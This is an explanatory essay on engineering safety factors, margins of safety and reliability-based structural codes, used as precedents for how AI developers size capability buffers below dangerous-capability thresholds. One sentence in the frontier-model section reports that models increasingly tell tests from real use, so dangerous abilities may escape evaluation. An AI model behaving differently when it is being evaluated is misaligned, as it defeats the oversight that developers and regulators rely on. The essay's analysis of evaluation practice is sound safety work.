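# Engineering safety factors and design margins as precedents for AI capability buffers

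## What safety factors, margins and capability buffers are

A safety factor is the ratio of a structure's required strength to the worst load its designers expect. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 must be able to carry twice that load. Engineers use safety factors because loads, materials and calculations are always somewhat uncertain, and because hardware wears out. People have probably added spare strength to houses and tools for as long as they have made them, but explicit safety factors are fairly recent. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) traces the earliest recorded use of the term to W. J. M. Rankine's 1858 manual of applied mechanics. In the 1860s, the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts in tension.

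Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), and the European Union (EU), have recently adopted a device similar to an engineering safety margin, called a capability buffer. It is the distance a developer keeps between what an AI model can do in tests and the level of ability the developer judges dangerous. The buffer has to allow for the possibilities that tests may underestimate the model's abilities and that the model may become more capable after release. How far engineering can guide the size of the buffer depends on what an engineer's margin measures, which differs from what the everyday words suggest.

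### Load, strength and failure

A load is anything a structure has to bear, such as weight, wind, internal pressure or the jolt of a landing. Design starts from the limit load, which NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) defines as the maximum load, or combination of loads, that a structure may experience in its service life under all expected conditions of operation. Larsen and Raju's *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach* describes an airliner's limit load as the highest that any aircraft in the fleet is expected to meet in its lifetime, and gives a typical design life as 75,000 take-offs and landings over 30 years. Spacecraft engineers know less about the conditions their structures will face, so they usually add an allowance for uncertainty to the limit load before applying any safety factor.

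Strength is the highest load a part can bear before it fails. NASA counts as failure rupture, collapse, excessive deformation and anything else that leaves a structure unable to carry its loads or do its job. Each way of failing is called a failure mode. A metal bar under tension may yield, meaning it stretches permanently, or it may snap. A slender bar under compression may buckle, bowing suddenly sideways. Repeated loads can crack a bar over the years even when each is far too small to break it, which engineers call fatigue.

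Designers deliberately base their strength figures on the weakest material they could plausibly receive. Larsen and Raju report that the statistical minimum is stricter for a structural member that carries its load alone than for one whose load neighbouring members could take over. Because designers also assume high loads, the calculation is already conservative before they apply a safety factor. *Stressing Structure*, a Kitplanes guide for people who build their own aircraft, concludes that calculation therefore gives a load the part should withstand, and that only a test can find the load at which it breaks.

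### A worked example

Take a steel rod with a limit load of 100 kilonewtons (kN), roughly the weight of ten tonnes. The designer applies a safety factor of 1.5, the figure that the US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) sets for transport aircraft. The rod must then withstand 150 kN, its ultimate load. Suppose that it snaps at 165 kN. The margin of safety compares the strength the rod has with the strength it needs:

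margin of safety = strength / (limit load × safety factor) − 1

= 165 / (100 × 1.5) − 1 = 0.10

The margin is positive if the rod is stronger than the rule requires and negative if it is weaker. Its size shows how much the limit load could rise before the rod no longer had its full factor of 1.5. Here the load could rise by 10%, to 110 kN. A rod with zero margin is acceptable because it still meets the requirement. In this example it would break at 150 kN, which is 50% more than the worst load anyone expects.

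Other fields use the same terms differently. *Allowable Stresses and Loads*, a set of course notes from Missouri S&T, defines the margin as the safety factor minus one, and a structure with no margin presumably fails. Under this definition, which counts from the limit load alone, the same rod has a margin of 65%. The aerospace definition is more useful because it separates the reserve that the rules require from any excess. Hansson describes a third usage, in which a safety margin is an added distance, such as the minimum spacing between aircraft in flight.

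A margin applies to only one load case and one failure mode of a part, so a designer has to work out a separate margin for each combination. Suppose the machine also sometimes pushes on the rod with up to 60 kN, and the rod yields at 132 kN and buckles at 81 kN. For yielding, the designer uses a factor of 1.1, a common choice in spacecraft.

| Load case | Failure mode | Limit load (kN) | Safety factor | Required strength (kN) | Strength (kN) | Margin of safety |
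|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull | Snapping | 100 | 1.5 | 150 | 165 | +0.10 |
| Pull | Yielding | 100 | 1.1 | 110 | 132 | +0.20 |
| Push | Buckling | 60 | 1.5 | 90 | 81 | −0.10 |

The rod meets the requirement under its largest load but fails it under a smaller one. Analysts therefore calculate a margin for every type of failure they can think of and report the lowest, here −0.10. A thicker or shorter rod would fix the buckling problem. A stronger grade of steel might not help, since the buckling of a slender bar depends mostly on its shape and stiffness.

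Designers can also combine safety factors by multiplying them. Kitplanes gives the example of an extra factor of 1.33 for an engineer who is unsure of the loads. Applied to the pull on the rod, it raises the required strength to 199.5 kN and lowers the margin against snapping from +0.10 to −0.17, even though the steel is the same. A margin therefore makes sense only alongside the factors used to calculate it. Engineers can't keep adding factors indefinitely, because an aeroplane with a factor of 100 throughout would be too heavy to fly.

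### What a margin may have to cover

A safety factor covers some of the uncertainty about the load, which may be higher than forecast, and about the material, which may come from a poor batch. Statistics can describe how both vary, but Hansson explains that engineers often cannot replace the factor with a calculated probability of failure. Most test data on materials fall near the average, where the candidate probability curves are nearly the same. Failures happen in the tails, where the curves differ widely and there is little data to choose between them.

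Poor workmanship can also weaken a structure, as when someone drills a hole in the wrong place or a bond fails to form. For structures whose strength depends on workmanship, NASA's standard describes proof-testing each flight unit at a load above the limit load but below the load that would make it yield.

The calculation itself may also be wrong. The European space standards body, ECSS (2019), uses one factor for how well the mathematical model represents the hardware and another for how far the design may still change or grow. A factor is a crude way to allow for errors in the model, but it is hard to see a better one because, as Hansson remarks, a calculation can hardly include a correction for its own possible errors.

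Fatigue and corrosion weaken a part over time, even if it was strong enough when new. Engineers sometimes express the reserve against this deterioration as the ratio of the part's estimated life to the service life they allow, both measured in years or cycles.

The hardest case for a safety factor is a failure mode that nobody has thought of. If a designer makes a part thicker to keep it from snapping, the extra thickness may or may not help against an unknown threat, and nobody can check in advance. Modlin and Zipay (2014), in *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft*, warn that a high factor cannot make up for a brittle material, a bad design or poor quality control.

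Engineers disagree about how much of this list a single safety factor should cover. Hansson reports that standard accounts of structural mechanics include human error and faulty theory. Modlin and Zipay exclude analysis errors and variations in material from the aircraft factor, and BSI's *Space engineering structural factors of safety for spaceflight hardware* excludes "a lack of engineering effort". Differences in scope explain part of the disagreement. Hansson is writing about safety factors in general, whereas Modlin and Zipay mean one factor inside a system where material statistics and quality inspections cover the other problems. A factor of 1.5 therefore offers more protection in a trade with good inspectors and well-tested alloys than in a trade with neither, which is a problem for anyone who wants to borrow the number.

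The values chosen for safety factors come largely from experience. Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, compare them to the rule that a driver should stay three seconds behind the car in front. That rule reflects a good deal of knowledge about brakes and reaction times, but a driver can follow it without having that knowledge. Toxicologists have a similar rule for chemicals. They take the highest dose that produced no observed harm in animals, then commonly divide it by 10 to allow for differences between animals and people, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. The margin covers the differences between the animals tested and the people the limit is meant to protect. Clausen and Cantwell accept such rules as a practical way to make decisions with incomplete data, but they add that the impression that a factor works can itself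 be based on scarce information.

### Frontier models, thresholds and buffers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. General-purpose models can perform a wide variety of tasks, from writing software to answering biology questions. Before releasing a frontier model, developers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to draw out the most the model can do, through better prompts, software tools, extra training or more computation per answer. This effort is called elicitation. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes evaluations that aim to measure a model's full capabilities, so that developers do not underestimate the risk. Measuring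 full capabilities has become harder. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer judges stronger safeguards necessary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) places one at AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential. The matching safeguards include filters on what the model will answer, checks on who gets exemptions from those filters, and protection of the model against theft. The capability buffer is the gap below the threshold. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model under its ordinary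 safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, calls for a "safety margin", the same term engineers use.

Measured capability corresponds to the load, the threshold and the safeguards behind it correspond to the strength, and the buffer between them is the margin. Capability counts as the load because the safeguards have to withstand it. Failure is a model in use whose dangerous abilities exceed what its safeguards can contain. Like the designer of the rod, the developer can keep the load down or build something stronger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes both remedies: a model may go ahead if its capabilities are below the threshold, or if they are above it and adequate safety measures are in place. A model also needs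 a buffer for each dangerous ability, just as the rod needs a margin for buckling as well as for snapping, because a wide gap in biology is no evidence of a wide gap in hacking.

Load and strength share a unit, so an engineer can divide a strength of 165 by a load of 150. An AI developer usually has a set of test scores and a threshold described in words, with no agreed scale for dividing one by the other. A capability buffer is therefore closer to the spacing between aircraft than to a safety factor of 1.5.

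The margins also shrink for different reasons. A structure mostly loses its margin because corrosion and fatigue weaken it, or because its load gradually increases as owners add equipment and find new uses. Engineers have time to notice. If the load on the rod grew by 1% a year, its margin of 0.10 against snapping would last between nine and ten years, and the rod would still have its safety factor of 1.5 at that point. An AI system's margin can shrink because attackers find ways around its safeguards, but it shrinks mainly because capability, the equivalent of load, rises. This can happen even after a model is approved. Bengio and colleagues find that improvements come increasingly from post-training enhancements, which are techniques that developers apply after a model's main training run, such as refining it for particular tasks or letting it compute for longer before it answers. These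 enhancements can move a model closer to a threshold while its safeguards remain unchanged since release.

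## How aircraft came to use a factor of 1.5 and what it covers

A factor of 1.5 is low by older standards. Nineteenth-century engineers mostly gave iron bridges and steam boilers factors between 3 and 10, often on thin evidence. Fairbairn (1864), in *Experiments to Determine the Effect of Impact, Vibratory Action, and Long-Continued Changes*, recounts how the designers of the Conway and Britannia bridges in Wales, wrought-iron tubes that trains ran through, first planned for six times the heaviest load, then raised this to eight because nobody had built that way before. When the bridges proved sound, engineers went back to six. Contractors then built poor imitations, some of them close to breaking under little more than twice their permanent load. After a run of breakdowns, many engineers called for a factor of eight or even ten. Isambard Kingdom Brunel was willing to load a bridge to between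 a third and two-fifths of its breaking weight, which is a factor of 2.5 to 3.

The Board of Trade, the government department that regulated British railways, ruled that the stress in a wrought-iron bridge should not exceed 5 tons per square inch. A table in *Safe Or Working Stresses For Cast Iron Wrought Iron And Steel* gives the Board's safety factor for such bridges as 4 in tension. Fairbairn could not find out where the figure came from, and when he asked, the Board restated the rule.

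Fairbairn tested it himself, with the Board's support. A water wheel lowered a weight onto a 20-foot wrought-iron beam and lifted it about eight times a minute, day and night. The beam survived nearly 600,000 loadings at a quarter of its breaking weight and another 400,000 at two-sevenths. It then broke after 5,175 loadings at two-fifths, the upper end of Brunel's range. Fairbairn repaired the beam, and it survived about three million more loadings at a quarter before breaking after 313,000 at a third. A bridge loaded 100 times a day would reach 313,000 loadings in under nine years. Fairbairn concluded that the Board's 5 tons was ample, although his evidence came from a single beam that had been repaired partway through the tests.

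Boiler engineers used accident records to judge safety factors. *Modern Steam Practice* (Winton, 1883) gives Rankine's factor for boilers as 8 and the usual British practice as about 6. The Manchester Steam Users' Association, which Fairbairn founded to prevent explosions, accepted 4 for boilers that were well built and regularly examined, and the boilers it guaranteed had a good safety record. Winton's guide does not apply the factor of 4 to ships' boilers, because inspectors often could not examine them as carefully. The US Code of Federal Regulations still requires a factor of at least 4 for steam locomotive boilers.

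### From 2.0 to 1.5

Aircraft could not carry so much spare metal. *Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978), a history of US Air Force practice, quotes a 1900 letter in which Wilbur Wright told his father that he was building his machine to hold about five times his own weight. Factors soon fell. *The Problem of Structural Safety with Particular Reference to Safety Requirements* (Ebner, 1957) cites a French proposal of 1.8 to 2.0 in 1911 and a German one of 3 in 1912.

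In the 1920s the US Army gave each type of aircraft a design load factor, meaning the acceleration, in multiples of gravity (g), that its structure had to withstand without breaking. Engineers assumed that pilots would typically reach about half of this load, so they called the safety factor 2.0, but nothing prevented pilots from going higher. In 1924 James Doolittle pulled a fighter up at 7.8 g when its design load factor was 8.5 g, which left a safety factor of about 1.09. The Army raised the design load factor for fighters to 12 g.

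By 1930 a PW-9 fighter had reached 9 g in flight tests, and engineers had measured loads on its tail at about two-thirds of the design values. One report assumed that the factor ought to be 2.0 and recommended higher design loads. Another took the same data as a sign that aircraft actually had a factor of 1.5. Muller and Schmid remark that the data could not establish either value statistically, and that the 9 g reading, compared with the design value of 12 g, would have supported a factor of only 1.33.

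Aircraft were regularly flying at two-thirds of their design load or more, and their structures were holding up. This experience led the Air Corps to adopt 1.5 for tail loads in 1930 and for the whole structure in March 1934. The civil rules followed the same year, and the present rule for airliners, 14 CFR 25.303, keeps the same figure. The safe flights were fair evidence that 1.5 was enough for the aircraft of the time, but they could not show whether 1.4 would also have been enough.

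The change from 2.0 to 1.5 did not in itself make aircraft weaker. The same fighter, built to withstand 12 g, has a limit of 6 g under a factor of 2.0 and 8 g under a factor of 1.5. F. R. Shanley, who worked on the civil requirements, favoured 1.5 because it kept the permitted loads high, and he noted that it imposed no penalty on existing aircraft. The Air Corps added an operating envelope for pilots, a range of speeds and accelerations within which the structure must not deform permanently.

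Ebner's comparison of national rules also shows that a safety factor can't be judged without the load it multiplies. Germany used a factor of 1.8 from 1936 to 1945, higher than the American 1.5. For very large aircraft, however, the German rules multiplied 1.8 by a limit of 2.0 g, giving 3.6 g, while the American rules multiplied 1.5 by 2.5 g, giving 3.75 g, and so required 4% more strength.

### The aluminium story

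A neater explanation of the number is still in circulation. The aluminium alloy 24ST breaks at roughly 1.5 times the stress at which it yields. A part made of it that only just avoids yielding at limit load will therefore only just avoid breaking at 1.5 times that load, and the factor supposedly came from this ratio. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, test the story against a 1940 handbook of aircraft materials, from which these values come:

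| Material | Breaking stress divided by yield stress |
|---|---|
| Spruce, in compression | 1.25 |
| X-4130 steel | 1.27 to 1.29 |
| 24SRT aluminium sheet | 1.30 |
| Spruce, in bending | 1.52 |
| 1025 steel | 1.53 |
| 24ST aluminium sheet | 1.55 |
| 17ST aluminium sheet | 1.72 |

When the Air Corps chose 1.5, the aluminium in use was 17ST, which would have implied a factor of 1.7. The table does not fully rule out the story, since 1025 steel was common in the 1920s and its ratio is close to 1.5. The dates are better evidence against it, because the Air Corps was already using 1.5 for tails before it began to use 24ST. A. Epstein, who wrote the Air Corps's structural specification, recalled that the new alloy supported the decision but did not cause it. He said the factor originated in an opinion about what was representative of service flying.

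In 1939 the chief of the structures branch at Wright Field, the Air Corps's engineering centre, believed the story and seriously considered lowering the factor, because newer alloys yielded closer to their breaking point. The factor stayed at 1.5 because someone explained that it covered the many uncertainties of design, including fatigue, inaccurate stress analysis and variations in metal thickness.

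### What the factor covers

Zipay and colleagues, who are NASA engineers, define the factor's scope more narrowly. They say it covers accidental loads above the limit and the extra bending those loads cause, which could endanger the structure. It also covers parts that are thinner than the stress calculation assumed but still within the drawing's tolerance.

The list includes thin parts because a large vehicle has tens of thousands of parts and analysts cannot work out each one at its smallest permitted size. The Space Shuttle's rules let them assume a thickness up to 10% above the minimum for parts sized by strength. A part made at the minimum could then be about 9% thinner than analysts had assumed, which in simple tension would reduce a factor of 1.5 to 1.36. The International Space Station's stricter rules required analysts to assume the minimum thickness for pressure vessels and for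 parts with no other part to share their load, because the station would spend more than 15 years in orbit without inspection or repair.

The same engineers say the factor is not meant to cover errors of analysis, poor design, scatter in material strength or manufacturing mistakes, though it may by chance keep a part with a misdrilled hole from failing.

They argue that the factor cannot cover modelling errors because it is older than computer modelling. This is weak as history, because engineers in the 1930s made errors in hand calculations, and both the 1939 explanation and Ebner's list of a safety factor's purposes include allowing for inaccurate stress calculations. Excluding modelling errors makes more sense as a rule for working engineers, because someone who relies on the factor to absorb a bad calculation is using up strength that the aircraft may need in a storm.

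### Flights beyond the limit load

Such storms are rare, but they have destroyed airliners. In 1963 a Northwest Orient Boeing 720 broke up in a thunderstorm over the Everglades. Three years later a gust near Gotemba in Japan loaded a BOAC Boeing 707 far beyond its design limit. A tornado near Rotterdam destroyed a Fokker F28 in October 1981 and killed all 17 people on board. Airliners have also broken up for reasons other than weather. In 1991 a thrust reverser, which slows an aircraft after landing, deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767. The aircraft disintegrated over Thailand and 223 people died.

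Crews in other emergencies landed their aircraft. In 1979 a TWA Boeing 727 rolled over twice and fell about 34,000 feet in 63 seconds, exceeding the airframe's speed limit. It landed at Detroit with substantial damage and no deaths. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747SP lost power in one engine, rolled and dived 30,000 feet, and the people on board felt up to 5 g. Modlin and Zipay add a 1989 United Airlines flight whose cargo door blew out near Honolulu. Nine passengers died, but the damaged aircraft landed with everyone else.

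The China Airlines dive exceeded the load that the factor covers. The American limit for large transports is 2.5 g, so a factor of 1.5 guarantees strength only up to 3.75 g, and the aircraft was presumably stronger than the rule required. The cases prove that aircraft do exceed their limit loads, but they are a partial list of dramatic events and don't help much in judging how many more aircraft would have been lost with a factor of 1.4.

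### Why spacecraft use 1.4

The lower factor for spacecraft came from the booster for the X-20 Dyna-Soar, a crewed space glider that the US Air Force was developing. The Air Force's aircraft laboratory studied whether the booster needed a factor of 1.5, and its engineers settled on 1.4 against breaking to save weight. They paired it with a factor of 1.1 against yielding because they were unsure how large pressure vessels would behave under flight loads and heat.

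The second factor, 1.1 on yield, matters only for some metals. A part made of an alloy such as 24ST, which breaks at 1.55 times its yield stress, has to be thick enough not to yield at 1.1 times the limit load, so it will not break until about 1.7 times that load. If the alloy breaks at only 1.2 times its yield stress, a part strong enough to meet the 1.4 factor on breaking also meets the yield requirement. NASA's programmes later adopted the 1.4 but accepted a yield factor of 1.0, which removed some strength from structures made of softer alloys. Muller and Schmid write that the laboratory had intended the 1.4 only for the X-20 booster and only together with the 1.1.

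NASA made up for the lower factor by making overloads less likely. Engineers updated the flight software on launch day to control loads during ascent, restricted manoeuvres on re-entry, and used instruments on the vehicle to check their models against real flights. These controls did not prevent every overload. On the first Shuttle flight, a pressure wave from booster ignition buckled a strut. Before the third, the wind changed direction between the last weather balloon and the launch, and one spot on the wing took slightly more than its limit load, though inspectors found no damage.

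In the 1990s NASA asked structural engineers from all its centres to agree on common minimum safety factors. They chose 1.4 for metal structures on both crewed and robotic spacecraft. Even the engineers who worked on robotic spacecraft saw no case for a lower factor, because it would save too little weight to justify the added risk.

### What a lower factor saves

Zipay and colleagues quantify that trade-off using a study of aluminium aircraft built between 1930 and 1950, in which structural weight was proportional to the safety factor raised to the power 0.604. Lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 therefore reduces structural weight by about 4% (1 − (1.4/1.5)^0.604). Lowering it from 1.5 to 1.25 reduces it by about 10.5%.

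Later designs suggest that even these figures are too high. Muller and Schmid describe a 1970s fighter whose designers calculated that its structure would weigh 5,095 pounds with a factor of 1.5 and 5,433 pounds with 1.875. The increase is under 7%, while the older formula predicts 14%. Muller and Schmid estimate that a factor of 1.25 would save about 4% on the same aircraft. Changing the factor hardly affects the flaps, actuators and seals that make up much of a wing's weight, and some of the remaining metal is needed to resist fatigue.

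A lower factor saves weight but adds risk, which Zipay and colleagues illustrate with a deliberately simple model. It assumes that loads follow a bell curve centred on zero, that the limit load lies three standard deviations out, and that every part breaks at exactly its required strength. The chance that a given load breaks the structure is then about 3 in a million with a factor of 1.5, 13 in a million with 1.4 and 88 in a million with 1.25. Raising the factor from 1.4 to 1.5 therefore cuts the risk to about a quarter, for the last 4% of weight. Real loads may not follow a bell curve that far out, so the comparison is more useful than the absolute values.

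The NASA engineers would rather save weight elsewhere, through tighter manufacturing tolerances, hand-picked material or operating rules that remove the worst loads. They also object to adding arbitrary uncertainty factors early in a design, because the extra metal is hard to take out later. Trimming weight cost the Apollo programme about $10,000 a pound, and the Shuttle programme $50,000.

### A factor in place of a test

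Some spacecraft engineers have used a high safety factor to justify not testing a structure. Zipay and colleagues trace the habit to a series of limited permissions. Early in the Shuttle programme, some Air Force payloads needed modifications after they had passed tests to ultimate load, and engineers agreed to approve the changes by calculation if they showed a factor of 2.0. Parts of the Hubble Space Telescope and the Shuttle's boosters also flew untested with a factor of 2.0, and the space station's rules allowed the same factor for untested structures designed mainly for loads in orbit. More projects adopted it until many designers treated it as a general rule. The rule was never consistent, since NASA's Goddard centre recommended 2.6 for untested structures and the launch shroud of the Skylab space station had used 3.0.

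A larger factor cannot replace a test, because the factor multiplies the load the analyst calculated, even if that load is wrong. Suppose an analyst misreads how force travels through a frame and expects a bracket to carry 10 kN when it will carry 30 kN. With a factor of 2.0, the bracket is built for 20 kN and fails in normal service. A test that loads the whole frame would expose the mistake.

The US Air Force normally restricted new aircraft to 80% of limit load until a sister airframe had passed a ground test to ultimate load. That test cost too much to justify for one-off prototypes, so the Air Force designed them to a higher factor of 1.875, which is 1.5 divided by 0.8. This made the structure of the YF-16, the prototype of the F-16 fighter, 6.6% heavier. Each prototype still had to undergo a ground test to 110% of limit load and carry instruments to monitor loads in flight. NASA's Constellation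 programme later required structural testing regardless of the factor of safety, and engineers had to justify each exception separately.

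## Partial safety factors and reliability targets in structural codes

Aircraft makers can check a factor of 1.5 by loading a complete airframe on the ground. Most bridges and buildings are too big and too individual to test this way. Civil engineers rely on calculation instead, as *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains. Until the 1960s, structural codes required engineers to keep the calculated stress in each member under its expected loads below a set fraction of the stress at which the material fails. A limit of 60% of the yield stress, for example, is a safety factor of 5/3. Committees chose these fractions from experience, and nobody knew what risk of failure they implied.

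### Why one factor gives uneven safety

In 1980 the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) published a study by Bruce Ellingwood, Theodore Galambos, James MacGregor and Allin Cornell that became the basis of modern US load rules. One of its examples compares two concrete roofs, a heavy slab on beams and a light folded plate, designed for the same snow and the same permitted stresses. The heavy roof is less likely to fail because engineers can predict a roof's own weight, called its dead load, much better than they can predict snow.

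Suppose two roofs each have a safety factor of 5/3. If dead load makes up 80% of the first roof's design load, the snow can reach 4.3 times its design value before the roof fails, compared with 1.8 times for the second roof, where dead load makes up only 20%.

A single factor can give even less protection when one load opposes another. Suppose wind puts one side of a structure under 500 pounds per square inch (psi) of tension, while the structure's weight compresses the same spot by 400 psi. The net tension is 100 psi, so a material that can withstand 200 psi appears to have a safety factor of 2. But a wind load only 20% higher raises the wind's tension to 600 psi and the net tension to 200 psi, which is enough to break the material. Investigators have blamed this weakness for the collapse of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England.

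### The reliability index

The remedy is to measure how uncertain each quantity is. Let R be a structure's strength and S the load on it, with means μR and μS and standard deviations σR and σS. The structure fails when R − S is less than zero. If R and S are independent and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), then R − S is also normal. Its mean is μR − μS. Its standard deviation is √(σR² + σS²), because uncertainty about the load widens the spread of the gap just as uncertainty about the strength does. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives the reliability index:

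β = (μR − μS) / √(σR² + σS²)

The reliability index β is the number of standard deviations between the average margin (resistance minus load) and failure, which occurs when the margin falls below zero. If the margin is normally distributed, the probability of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

Two hypothetical structures, A and B, both have an average strength of 150 and an average load of 100. A has well-controlled materials and a predictable load, while B has twice as much scatter in both strength and load.

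Structure A: R = 150 ± 7.5, S = 100 ± 10

β = 50 / √(56.25 + 100) = 50 / 12.5 = 4.0

Structure B: R = 150 ± 15, S = 100 ± 20

β = 50 / √(225 + 400) = 50 / 25 = 2.0

The ratio of average strength to average load is 1.5 in both A and B, but A's probability of failure is about 3 in 100,000 and B's is about 2 in 100, roughly 700 times higher. To make B as safe as A, its builders could raise its average strength to 200 without adding scatter, or halve the scatter in both strength and load. This ratio of averages is less demanding than the aircraft factor of 1.5, which compares a deliberately low estimate of strength with the highest load anyone expects.

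### Turning the index into design rules

Few designers have the data or time to calculate β for every beam, so code writers do the probability calculations in advance and give designers a short list of factors to apply. The code writers first list the limit states, the conditions in which a structure is no longer fit for its purpose. Ultimate limit states, such as fracture, buckling and overturning, can kill people. Serviceability limit states, such as sagging floors and leaking tanks, are less dangerous, so code writers accept a higher probability of them.

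Code writers then take characteristic values from the tails of the distributions. For most materials, the characteristic strength is the value that 95% of samples exceed. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, by Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), puts this at 84% of the average for concrete in compression and 71% for timber, whose strength varies more. For wind and snow, codes commonly use the load with a 2% chance of being exceeded in any year, which corresponds to a return period of 50 years. Estimates of that load are based on past weather, which may be a poor guide as the climate changes.

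Designers then multiply each characteristic load by its own partial safety factor and reduce the characteristic strength by another. Structure A shows where such factors come from. Code writers look for the most likely combination of high load and low strength that would just cause failure. A formula from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, JRC (2024), places each quantity at its mean plus or minus αβσ, where α is its share of the total uncertainty. For A's load, α is 10/12.5 = 0.8, and for its strength it is 7.5/12.5 = 0.6. With a target β of 4.0:

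design load = 100 + 0.8 × 4.0 × 10 = 132

design strength = 150 − 0.6 × 4.0 × 7.5 = 132

If the characteristic load is the value with a 2% chance of being exceeded, it is 120.5, and the load factor is 132/120.5 = 1.10. The strength that 95% of samples exceed is 137.7, so the strength factor is 137.7/132 = 1.04. Together the factors come to 1.14, and the rest of the 1.5 comes from the cautious characteristic values. Comparing factors between codes is therefore misleading unless the characteristic values are also comparable. For example, Köhler and colleagues estimate that only about 1 piece of steel in 10,000 is weaker than the characteristic value the Eurocodes use, which helps explain how the codes can set steel's partial factor at 1.0, compared with 1.5 for concrete.

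### Calibration in the United States

The calculation needs a target β, and there was no agreed level of acceptable risk from which to derive one. The National Bureau of Standards team instead calculated the β of structures that met the codes of the day. The results varied a great deal:

| Member designed to 1970s codes | Main loads | β over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Brick wall, inspected work | Dead and live | 7.4 |
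| Brick wall, uninspected work | Dead and live | 4.7 |
| Reinforced concrete beam | Dead and live | 2.8 |
| Steel beam | Dead and live | 2.5 |
| Steel beam, Boston | Dead, live and earthquake | 2.0 |
| Steel beam, Los Angeles | Dead, live and earthquake | 1.5 |

Live load is the weight of people, furniture and other movable things. The team set reliability targets near the middle of existing practice: 3.0 for dead load with live load or snow, 2.5 when wind was included and 1.75 for earthquakes. Taken literally, these targets correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 700, 1 in 160 and 1 in 25 over 50 years.

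The team deliberately set the low earthquake target to keep existing practice unchanged. Buildings seemed to fail less often than calculated, perhaps because walls and cladding carry some of the load assigned to the frame in the calculation. The team thought the whole profession should debate whether to justify the difference or remove it.

A fixed set of factors cannot hit the target for every mix of loads, so the team looked for the closest fit. For each mix they calculated the strength a member would need to meet the target exactly and the strength that a given set of factors would require. They chose factors that made the squared differences small, giving more weight to common mixes and treating excess strength and missing strength as equally bad. They also made allowances for their audience. The best factor for dead load was about 1.1, but they used 1.2 because they doubted that engineers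 would accept anything so low. The combinations they recommended were:

| Situation | Load the structure must withstand |
|---|---|
| Dead load alone | 1.4 dead |
| Peak live load | 1.2 dead + 1.6 live |
| Peak snow | 1.2 dead + 1.6 snow + (0.5 live or 0.8 wind) |
| Peak wind | 1.2 dead + 1.3 wind + 0.5 live |
| Peak earthquake | 1.2 dead + 1.5 earthquake + (0.5 live or 0.2 snow) |
| Wind or earthquake opposing dead load | 0.9 dead − (1.3 wind or 1.5 earthquake) |

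Each combination puts one changeable load at its peak and the others at more ordinary levels, since a record snowfall and a record gale are unlikely to coincide. The last row addresses the problem of opposing loads. In the wind example, the designer can now count on only 360 psi of compression (0.9 × 400) and must assume 650 psi of pull (1.3 × 500). The net tension of 290 psi exceeds the material's limit of 200 psi, so the design fails the check it passed under the old method.

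In this approach, called load and resistance factor design, committees for steel, concrete and timber kept the right to set their own strength factors, and therefore their own β. The US national load standard adopted the load combinations in 1982, and NIST reports that they remained essentially unchanged through the 1998 edition.

### Targets in the Eurocodes

The Eurocodes, Europe's common structural codes, publish target values of β. Countries can choose their own, but EN 1990, the code that sets out the basis of design for the others, recommends these:

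| Consequence class | Risk to life if the structure fails | β for 1 year | β for 50 years | Probability of failure in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC1 | Low | 4.2 | 3.3 | 5 in 10,000 |
| CC2 | Medium | 4.7 | 3.8 | 7 in 100,000 |
| CC3 | High | 5.2 | 4.3 | 9 in 1,000,000 |

The one-year and 50-year columns express nearly the same risk. A β of 4.7 means about 1.3 failures per million structures per year, or 65 per million over 50 years, which corresponds to a β of about 3.8. This conversion works if the chance of failure each year is independent of the other years, as it is with wind. If the main uncertainty is the strength of the concrete, a structure that survives its first year will probably survive the rest, so its 50-year risk is not much higher than its one-year risk.

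European countries are now moving to a second generation of Eurocodes. In Britain both generations are available until 30 March 2028, when BSI will withdraw the first. *EN 1990 Eurocode* (Formichi, 2025), a presentation by the chair of the committee responsible, shows that the new text keeps the central target β of 3.8 and the factors of 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.5 for variable ones. The new text also adds a class below CC1 and another, CC4, above CC3. Neither has a target β, and JRC advises designers of CC4 structures to analyse the risks case by case.

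The factors meet the target only on average. Köhler and colleagues checked 810 types of design case against the new rules. With the simplest of the three permitted ways of combining loads, the average β was 3.74, but individual values ranged from 2.4 to 4.5. Much of the scatter arises because the code applies the same factor of 1.5 to wind, snow and floor loads, although some are much less predictable than others. The scatter would roughly halve with separate factors of 1.94 for wind, 2.35 for snow and 1.60 for floor loads, along with 1.19 for permanent loads.

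The code writers did not adopt these values. Formichi quotes three reasons for caution from the Eurocodes' background report: the theory is open to question, existing structures have a satisfactory record, and the change could be expensive. The good record is a reasonable argument against sharply raising the snow factor, but it is less useful for deciding whether heavy structures contain more material than they need, because structures with excess material also stay standing. Formichi, Landi and Croce (2025), in *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors*, describe the discussion of targets and factors as still under way.

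A target can also come from economics. Vrouwenvelder (2023), in *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice*, gives a simple model in which extra strength X costs C1 per unit and the yearly probability of failure falls as exp(−X/a). If a failure costs Cf and the structure is in use for n years, the total cost is lowest when:

yearly probability of failure = a × C1 / (n × Cf)

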